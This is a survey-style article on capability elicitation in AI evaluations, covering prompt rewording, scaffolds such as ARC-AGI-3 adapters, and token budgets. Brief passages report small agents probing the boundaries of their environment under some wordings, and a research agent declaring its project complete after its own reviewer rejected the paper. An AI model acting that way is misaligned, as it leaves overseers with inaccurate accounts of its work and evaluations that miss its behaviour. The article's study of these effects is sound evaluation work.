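Rewording a request without changing its meaning usually moves a strong model's average score over many questions by only a few points. It can still change whether the model gets a particular question right. Adding one sentence of new information can move the average by tens of points. Studies of prompt sensitivity seem to contradict each other mainly because they measure different effects.

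### Formats and scoring programs

In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation after a label. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, they reported that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 points between formats. Papers from 2026 still cite this most extreme case as evidence that models are fragile.

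Hua and colleagues traced much of this sensitivity to scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. A template is the text around a question, such as the instruction and the labels on the answer options, and the question itself stays the same. On ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions that gave Gemma 2 such erratic scores, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the templates when a program compared the probabilities of the options. When another language model judged Gemma's written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge. This must be a misprint, since 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.)

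The ranking of the models also became steadier. For the four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the order never changed. On a set of maths problems, the ordinary scoring program already recognised different ways of writing the same answer, and the results hardly depended on the template with either scoring method. The remedy was accurate scoring, which doesn't have to involve a language model.

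The same study contains more evidence of sensitivity than its conclusion suggests. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the rest, whether the answer was right depended on the template. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% of the questions had answers that were all right or all wrong. Changes in individual answers can largely cancel out in an average, so the standard deviation could still be small.

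The wording of a prompt also affects how models judge answers. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models score the same answers under an original set of instructions and four rewordings. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models averaged 0.40 when the wording changed, compared with 0.89 when an identical prompt was repeated and 0.80 for people working from the reworded instructions. The models were more consistent when marking answers for correctness (0.47) than when rating open-ended replies (0.28).

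Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task than the correctness judges in the later study, because it only had to decide whether an answer matched a known correct one, while they scored answers from 1 to 5. Hua and colleagues also got nearly the same results from a second judge and from people. Their finding probably holds, but other researchers can't assume their own judges are as consistent.

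### Three prompts for the law school test

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. The first simply asked for the answer, the second cast the model as an instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method, and the third demanded only a single letter. The table shows two of the strongest models and the two weakest.

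| Model | Plain question | Expert role and method | Letter only | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 15 (1.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 27 (2.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | about 400 (38%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | about 365 (35%) |

For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku's statistical tests ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two prompts. Both models scored so close to 100% that no prompt could have helped them much, though a bad one could have hurt them. The two small models could have scored much higher or lower. Their averages also stayed within 2 points across prompts, but their results were too noisy to rule out a larger difference.

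The last column of the table is not in the paper, but it follows from a statistic that Ku reports, Cochran's Q. For three prompts,

Q = 3S / D,

where D is the number of questions that a model got right under some prompts and wrong under others. S measures how far apart the prompts' totals are: take the number of right answers under each prompt, subtract the average of the three, square the differences and add them up. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B gave 588, 600 and 587 right answers, so S is about 105. Since Q was 0.79, D is about 400. More than a third of its results changed between prompts while its average barely moved. Some would have changed even if Ku had repeated the same prompt, because the models' answers vary from run to run.

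A shorter test shows how easily such noise can be mistaken for a real effect. On 77 questions from the April 2025 exam, the Llama-based model scored 53.2% with the plain question and 70.1% when it had to answer with one letter. Anyone who ran only that test could have concluded that the letter-only prompt raised scores by about 17 points. On the 1,037 questions, that prompt did slightly worse than the plain one.

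Templates can still have very large effects when a question has no single proper answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about the same facts. A model could answer from memory or from the prompt. In one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing a neutral question with a line that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. "Of course" arguably indicates which kind of answer the writer wants, so the new wording partly changes the request.

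### Rewording the question itself

Users also vary the wording of the question itself. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks and put them to 13 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1. They had the models always pick the most probable next token, to keep chance out of the answers. Two automatic checks removed rewordings that changed the meaning. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and found that both versions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

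Average accuracy mostly changed by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3. Yet models got up to 47% of the questions right in some versions and wrong in others. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original GSM8K problems and 89.7% on average over all versions, but its results were mixed on 15% of the problems. Average accuracy can hide such differences. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy, to one decimal place, whether Faghih and colleagues used its answers to the original wording or its most frequent answers across versions, even though the two didn't match for 23% of the questions.

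All 13 models did slightly worse on GSM8K on average once the rewordings were included, losing 3.3 to 6.4 points. The original problems have been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on them and perform best on that wording. Slightly faulty rewordings may also explain some of the loss, since people rejected 2% to 8% of the pairs they checked. Faghih and colleagues say that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged.

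Larger models in the Qwen3 family gave more consistent answers than smaller ones, and reasoning at length made them more consistent still. But *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, a 2026 study of models that judge whether a robot has done its task, found that reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent when the instructions changed and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent.

Faghih and colleagues' suggested remedy is to have the model write several rewordings of a question before it answers. On hard factual questions, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, which the researchers interpret as recovering hidden knowledge. For several models, much of the gain probably came from more guessing. GPT-3.5 declined to answer far less often, so its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1 is a better example of recovered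 knowledge, because its correct answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong ones.

### How 93% can become 38%

*The Wording Effect*, by Thakur, An and colleagues at IBM (2026), tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on reworded versions of 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems as originally written. It solved 99.2% of them in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every version.

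The 38.2% score counts a problem as solved only if the model solved every version of it. The model could fail different problems on different versions, and no single wording produced that score. Suppose a model has a 93.4% chance of solving each version of a problem, independently of the others. Rewording then does no harm on average, but the chance of solving all n versions is 0.934ⁿ.

| Versions of each problem | Solved in every version |
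|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4% |
| 2 | 87.2% |
| 5 | 71.1% |
| 14 | 38.4% |
| 21 | 23.8% |

An original and 13 rewordings would therefore be enough to explain Phi-4's result. By the same calculation, GPT-5, which scored 98.8% on the law school test, would fall to 84% if it had to answer all 14 versions correctly. The close match for Phi-4 is partly luck. Thakur and colleagues give the average number of rewordings per problem as 20.2 in one place and roughly 13 in another, and real errors are unlikely to be independent, since some problems are harder than others.

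Chance also raises scores when a problem counts as solved if the model gets at least one version right. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, all eight models scored at least 89% by this measure, including one that got only 46.4% of the original questions right. Lucky guesses over a dozen or more tries could account for much of that, so the measure is better evidence of latent capability on problems that are hard to guess.

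But rewording did some harm in this experiment. Pooled across all models and benchmarks, extra whitespace turned 11.7% of right answers into wrong ones, and splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. Rewording also corrected some wrong answers, but not enough to offset the worst losses. The models averaged about 59% on the original problems, so to offset the loss of 48.9% of their right answers, they would have had to correct roughly 70% of their wrong ones, and no kind of rewording corrected more than 21.6%.

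Some of those rewordings may have damaged the problems. Language models wrote them, checked them and marked the answers, and nobody compared their decisions with a person's. In the paper's example, the original problem gives the thickness of several books and asks for the total. The printed extract of the split-up version asks how much thinner one book is than another, but contains no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which was correct if the full version also lacked the measurements.

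Three models appear in both studies of reworded questions, which makes it possible to compare them on GSM8K.

| Model | Original score, Faghih and colleagues | Mixed results | Original score, Thakur and colleagues | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9% | 28% | 82.6% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.0% | 22% | 87.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.2% | 21% | 48.0% | 84% |

Llama's original score was nearly the same in both studies, but it had mixed results on 28% of problems in one and 79% in the other. The model hadn't changed, so the difference must come from the number of rewordings, how drastic they were, and how the researchers marked the answers. Thakur and colleagues retold problems from the point of view of a chef or a detective and turned some into pseudo-code, while Faghih and colleagues changed only structure and tone.

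The Qwen3 row raises another problem, because the model scored 93.2% in one laboratory and 48.0% on the same benchmark in another. Qwen3 reasons at length, so it may have reached its output limit before giving an answer, or the judge may have misread its output. If so, some of its apparent sensitivity to wording came from the test set-up.

Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because strong models lost far more right answers than they gained. That is mostly because they got most of the original problems right. Phi-4 got 467 of the 500 right, so it could lose 467 and gain at most 33. A more useful measure is the share of problems a model solved in every version, and the strong models did better on it. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B solved about 38% of the GSM8K problems this way, while the three weakest models on that test solved less than 5%.

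### Agents that use tools

Most research on rewording has used single questions. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an agent works through many steps, so an early misreading can affect everything it does later.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, some as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents on 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing, files and code. They had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Many models did worse when the wording changed, though the size of the drop varied considerably. The latest models generally did somewhat better. The researchers found it odd that agents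 coped well with failing tools but less well with casual English.

The robustness score was the accuracy with rewordings divided by the accuracy with the original text, capped at 1. An agent that did much better with the rewordings therefore got the same score as one whose accuracy didn't change. The cap makes sense for a company that worries about reliability, but it hides the gains that interest someone looking for latent capability.

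One of the printed rewordings also makes the task easier. The original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The casual version names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital.

An instruction can also change how an agent works without changing how often it succeeds. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested six large open models on 24 programming tasks. Asking the models for several approaches, a comparison and then the best solution multiplied the amount of reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4. The success rate was 95.2%, against 96.5% without the request, a difference that chance could explain. Repeating the whole task word for word barely changed the cost, so the increase came from the extra work requested, not the length of the prompt. The tasks were too easy to show much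 improvement, and few involved design decisions where comparing approaches might help.

Small models can still be very sensitive to wording. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.913 on one short task under one wording and 0.551 under a neutral alternative. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes small agents working without much direction. Each agent kept the same general habits when the researchers reworded its instructions, but how often it showed them changed a lot. Llama 3.1 8B produced files in 30% to 100% of its runs, depending on the wording. Another model spent about three turns per run probing the boundaries of its environment under the original wording, and almost none after a rewording. A safety tester who used only the second wording might have concluded that this model never probed them.

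### Robots and the word "stove"

The largest recent effects of wording come from models that control robots. These models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested two of them, π0 and π0.5, in simulation.

| Model | Instruction | Success | Alternative | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" | 100% | "switch on the hot plate" | 2% |
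| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" | 100% | "turn on the stove" | 6% |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" | 69% | The same without "purple" | 8% |

These are extreme cases, because Watts and Cui looked for large differences. Their wider search better shows how common such effects are. On tasks that π0.5 had trained on, 44% of the pairs of phrases they compared showed a significant difference of at least 18 points. On other tasks only 5% did, about what chance would produce at the usual significance level. Deliberately convoluted instructions lowered success from 97% to 47% on the trained tasks and made no measurable difference on the rest, where the model succeeded about half the time.

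Rewording an instruction harms π0.5's performance more on the tasks it knows best. Watts and Cui suspect that this is because training taught it to respond to particular phrases in those tasks, and that language has little effect on it elsewhere. They cite earlier work in which a robot did just as well when its instruction was reworded or even replaced with nonsense, because it repeated a memorised movement regardless of the instruction. A model's score can therefore stay the same under every wording either because it understands them all or because it ignores them.

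Better wording could also bring out latent capability in robots. With its standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks involving objects whose names were missing from its training instructions. Watts and Cui tried dozens of phrases for each task and retested the best one to check that its result wasn't luck. With the best phrases, the difference shrank to 3 points. They then had a language model draw up 10 to 20 general rules, such as keeping the word "plate" instead of "dish", and rewrite new instructions to follow them. On tasks that hadn't contributed to the rules, this raised π0's success rate by a relative 16% to 27% for both natural and convoluted instructions.

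Experiments on the internals of robot models also suggest that a model often still has the ability to do a task when an instruction fails. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that after an instruction was reworded, a model's movements still contained information about the right task. Replacing one internal feature with its value from the standard instruction raised success from 60% to 96%.

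For ordinary language models, Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose a mathematical explanation. Let h₀ and h₁ be the internal states that two prompts with the same meaning produce at some layer of the model. As long as the two states are close, the difference between the log probabilities that the model gives to the correct next token satisfies, approximately,

|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

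where g measures how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in h₀. An image classifier that they examined mostly drew pictures of the same kind closer together as it processed them. Language models instead moved equivalent prompts further apart from layer to layer, which leaves room for different answers.

A high upper bound on the difference doesn't show that the difference is large, and the approximation gets worse as the states move apart. Liu and Chu also found that sensitivity fell when they forced the two states to be equal at one layer, but that is close to what anyone would expect. They tested models of at most 4 billion parameters, so their account may not apply to much larger ones.

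### One extra sentence for Claude Opus 5

None of these studies covers GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. Some of the most recent evidence is about the generation just before them, and about adding information more than rewording. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 a puzzle about 12 laboratories. Some laboratories had accidentally recorded every increase as a decrease and vice versa, and the model had to work out which ones. The best solution fitted 23 of 24 clues. A rival solution fitted 22 but agreed better with what a biologist would expect.

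The researchers wrote 48 such puzzles and presented each in several ways. Each percentage is the share of puzzles for which a model found the best solution.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory reports in ordinary prose | 65% | 27% |
| The same, with a request to look for a formal representation | 88% | 44% |
| The same, with one sentence saying that two laboratories did each experiment | 85% | 92% |
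| The clues as logical statements, without the reports | 90% | 96% |

The added sentence more than doubled Claude's score but did nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems to have worked out the pairing already. The general request to formalise did help GPT-5.6 Sol, although the paper doesn't test whether that gain could be chance. So a prompt that one leading model needs can make no difference to another.

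Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the clues is always better science than trusting biology, and a cautious reader might well doubt a report that contradicts well-established results. Still, Claude could solve the logical problem 96% of the time. A tester who gave it only the reports would have recorded 27%. Adding two sentences to the prompt could have raised that to 92%.

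## How large are elicitation gaps, and what produces them?

Further training and better scaffolds have each raised a model's score by more than 25 points in some experiments, and larger token budgets let models complete tasks that a smaller budget would have cut off. Rewording a request usually changes a strong model's average score by only a few points. GPT-4 gained most from the training OpenAI gave it before release, while the models of 2026 also gain a lot from longer runs and from software that keeps a record of what they have done.

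### Gains measured in training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a test of general knowledge may represent very different improvements, which makes it hard to compare techniques. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit: the extra computation, or "compute", that would produce the same improvement by training a bigger model. Suppose a model took an amount of compute C to train, and a technique such as chain of thought raises its score. Let C′ be the least compute that would train a model to reach the higher score without the technique. Then

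**compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C**

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, could use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

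The table shows some of the other estimates. The third column gives any extra training as a share of the original training compute, and the last gives the cost of running the model as a multiple of its original cost.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Few-shot prompting | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5× to 50× |
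| An agent that learns from its failed attempts | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80× |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Instruction tuning (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | 1× |

Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Many of these figures are lower bounds, because the researchers often knew only that a small model with the technique had beaten some larger model without it. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so people could afford to improve a model like GPT-4 even if they could never train one.

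A gain of 20 on one test is much less useful than 20 times the training compute, because more training tends to help with most tasks, while a calculator helps a model with sums but not with translation. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, often from the papers that introduced the techniques. Researchers who invent a technique have good reason to test it where it works well. Davidson and colleagues also did not determine how much several techniques would achieve together.

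### Training GPT-4 and tinkering with it

In March 2024 METR published an experiment that combined several techniques, using GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple website or researching a question online. METR started with the base version of GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that let it run commands and Python programs. Next it used the same scaffold with two versions that OpenAI had trained further. Then it kept the later version, from June 2023, and improved the scaffold in stages. The final agent had more tools and proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

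| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Simple | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 | More tools and a choice of eight actions | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two scores are treated as independent, the results fit a true gain of anywhere from zero to about 16 points, so METR's work may still have helped.

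The experiment suggested that people outside OpenAI could make modest gains by tinkering with a well-trained model. Tinkering could also backfire, since two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. An evaluator using either would have reported that GPT-4 was less capable.

METR thought its figures might be too high or too low. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts would have reduced the share of the gain due to OpenAI. It also chose some groups of tasks because a similar agent could already do a few of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. On the other hand, METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which gave it less control than having the weights, and it didn't try some obvious techniques. It expected "substantial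 headroom to remain".

### Checking and revising olympiad proofs

A year later, a scaffold alone produced a much larger gain. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the six problems from that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. Gemini wrote a proof and then improved it. Under a separate prompt, it graded the proof, listing every error and gap it found without repairing them. It could then delete mistaken complaints from the list before it revised the proof and the checking began again. The program accepted a proof only if it passed all five checks, and stopped if serious errors kept appearing.

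With this scaffold, Gemini, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 each solved five of the six problems. MathArena, which tests models on new mathematics competitions, had earlier let each model write 32 solutions to every problem and submit the one it rated best. With that method, Gemini scored 31.6%, GPT-5 38.1% and Grok-4 21.4%. Huang and Yang report their own result as about 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%. The higher figure would fit 36 of the olympiad's 42 marks, with one mark for partial work on the sixth problem.

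A second competition provides better evidence, because MathArena ran the published code itself. On the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after the code's release, Gemini scored 57.7% on its own and 94.5% with the scaffold. Those scores would have placed it 92nd and 3rd among the 434 human entrants.

Some of this gain came from letting Gemini use more reasoning tokens. It could use at most 32,768 per request, and it almost always used them all on its first attempt at an olympiad problem. Each further request gave it another 32,768. But a large total was not enough, since MathArena's 32 attempts could have used over a million reasoning tokens per problem. The scaffold let Gemini build on earlier work, whereas each of MathArena's attempts started from nothing. Huang and Yang ran their procedure "some number of times" without saying how many,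 so readers can't work out from the paper how much compute the improvement took.

The experiment also shows why it is hard to separate a gap caused by prompts from one caused by a limited compute budget. In early runs, Huang and Yang told Gemini to try induction on the first problem and analytic geometry on the second. When they later removed the hints, Gemini still solved both problems but needed more compute. A tester with a small budget might therefore have concluded that Gemini couldn't solve them without hints.

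None of the three models solved the sixth problem. Huang and Yang took this as a sign that some kinds of combinatorial reasoning were still hard for the models, but they had tried only one kind of scaffold.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

A scaffold can change a score so much that people disagree about whether the test is still the same. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the perfect score required what ARC Prize calls a "provider adapter".

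ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so a model loses marks for inefficient play as well as for failing to finish.

OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every action, the software discarded the private reasoning of the model being tested, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also began dropping the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about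 a sixth of the output tokens.

OpenAI sells these models and benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize later ran its own comparison. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, the standard set-up lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, while the adapter also preserves its private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. The table gives scores for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at each reasoning setting, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

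| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The adapter improved Astra's scores without using more compute. Every run with the adapter cost less than the cheapest standard run, and on games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra also scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum reasoning on the standard set-up. At the "none" setting there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handled the game's history.

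Commentators disagreed about what this meant. The adapter gave Astra access to its own earlier work, which the human players had in their heads and which the standard set-up had taken away. It held no information about the games and no program for solving them, yet the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the 99.9% to the scaffold, which engineers also call a harness.

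ARC Prize had a good reason for using it anyway. It wanted to compare models from different companies through the same simple interface, with no special settings for any of them, and it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the comparison may have been less neutral than intended. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface had.

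*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) helps settle such arguments by treating a success rate as a property of a model together with its tasks, available information, environment, scaffold and budget. On ARC-AGI-3, the games and rules stayed the same and only the scaffold changed. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can turn on both settings that OpenAI used in July, so the adapter counts as elicitation if the question is what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in their hands. By that measure, the standard result was 29.7 points too low. For ranking companies' models, though, the run with the adapter is a different test, and its 100% should not be compared with a rival's score on the standard one.

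ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because its human players had no code interpreter. This makes the comparison with people unfair, but the test still shows what Astra can do on a computer.

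### Larger token budgets

METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. Newer models can keep improving well beyond that. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two sets of cybersecurity tests. The combined results cover 12 models and seven benchmarks, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

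The researchers, most of them at AISI, used three simple methods. They allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on the main benchmarks, at least ten times what testers usually allow. When the running history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one it received a message suggesting that it refine the answer or try something quite different. It learned whether each answer was right in one version of the experiment, but only that the software had saved the answer in the other.

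These budgets are smaller than they sound, because the count includes everything the model reads, and an agent rereads its history at every step. With a history close to the 130,000-token limit, an agent would use 10 million tokens in fewer than 80 steps. METR counted tokens in much the same way in 2024, so the later models did make use of far larger budgets.

The effect depended on the type of task, as AISI showed in its July summary of the work.

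| Benchmark | Change in budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 1 million to 10 million tokens | About 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 1 million to 5 million tokens | About 22% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Beyond the usual budget | Little or none |

It is unclear from the summary whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If they are relative, a score of 40% on the software tasks would have risen to 50%.

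AISI thinks compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, but HealthBench offers no such check. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark. Being told whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, where it could guide further attempts. How realistic this feedback is depends on the task. A programmer can often test a repair before keeping it, but a scientist with a new question has no one to say which of several answers is correct.

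These gains can be roughly compared with those from training. MIRI, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold must use about 25 times as much compute when running the model to get the same performance. At that ratio, the tenfold increase in AISI's software tests would be equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training compute, which is at the low end of what Davidson and colleagues found for single techniques. The ratio varies by task, and larger models gain more from each extra token on long, difficult tasks.

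A larger budget doesn't help an agent that stops before using it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents worked on research projects for days and could check their remaining time and money at any point. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. In one run, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never changed course again, though 110 hours remained. On another benchmark, PostTrainBench, the testers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Some of the gap that seems to come from limited budgets therefore comes from scaffolds that let agents stop early.

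### Cyber tasks that agents solve late

AISI's clearest evidence about token budgets comes from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

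AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at about 5.4 points each. If the trend continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

In a separate study, AISI tested seven models on longer exercises in simulated networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special technical skill from the person running the model. Newer models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in one exercise, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

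Testing with a small token budget can also lead evaluators to underestimate how fast models are improving. AISI measures the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, that length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

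The token budget matters so much for these estimates because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task falls within a fairly narrow range. An agent that stops short of that range will usually fail, however many times it retries. The overall score rises smoothly because different tasks become solvable at different budgets.

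These results may not hold for every task. AISI notes, citing METR's results, that larger budgets may not keep improving performance on some software tasks. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, even though they score higher on average.

### What it costs to look for the ceiling

OpenAI's Noam Brown thinks evaluators are running into a practical limit. Palazzolo's *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* (July 2026) quoted him as saying at the ICML conference that models would soon be able to "work for weeks or indefinitely". Testing such models would also take weeks, and the tests might still end before the scores stopped rising.

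So far, money is a smaller obstacle than this suggests. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's cyber attempts cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full evaluation as five attempts at each of 107 tasks with the same limit. At AISI's average price, those 535 attempts would cost a little over $5,000 per model, which a government institute or a large company can easily afford.

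Costs rise quickly when evaluators vary the set-up or extend the budget. ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark, with two scaffolds and six reasoning settings, cost about $360,000. In MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on it that earlier models could not. At AISI's average price per token, one attempt of that length would cost at least $200, and an evaluation with 535 such attempts would cost more than $100,000. Prices per token have been falling, but models can also use more tokens than before.

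A shortage of time is harder to fix. A tester can run hundreds of attempts at once on different machines, but the steps within each attempt have to happen in order. Jorgensen and colleagues found that many short attempts are no substitute for a long one. If a model can make progress on a problem for a month, a tester has to wait a month to see how far it gets.

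## Can an evaluator know that nothing has been missed?

Testing cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. But a skilled search that finds nothing can show that the model is unlikely to have it, if the testers had at least the resources of the model's future users and someone tests again when better methods appear.

### Twenty months without chain of thought

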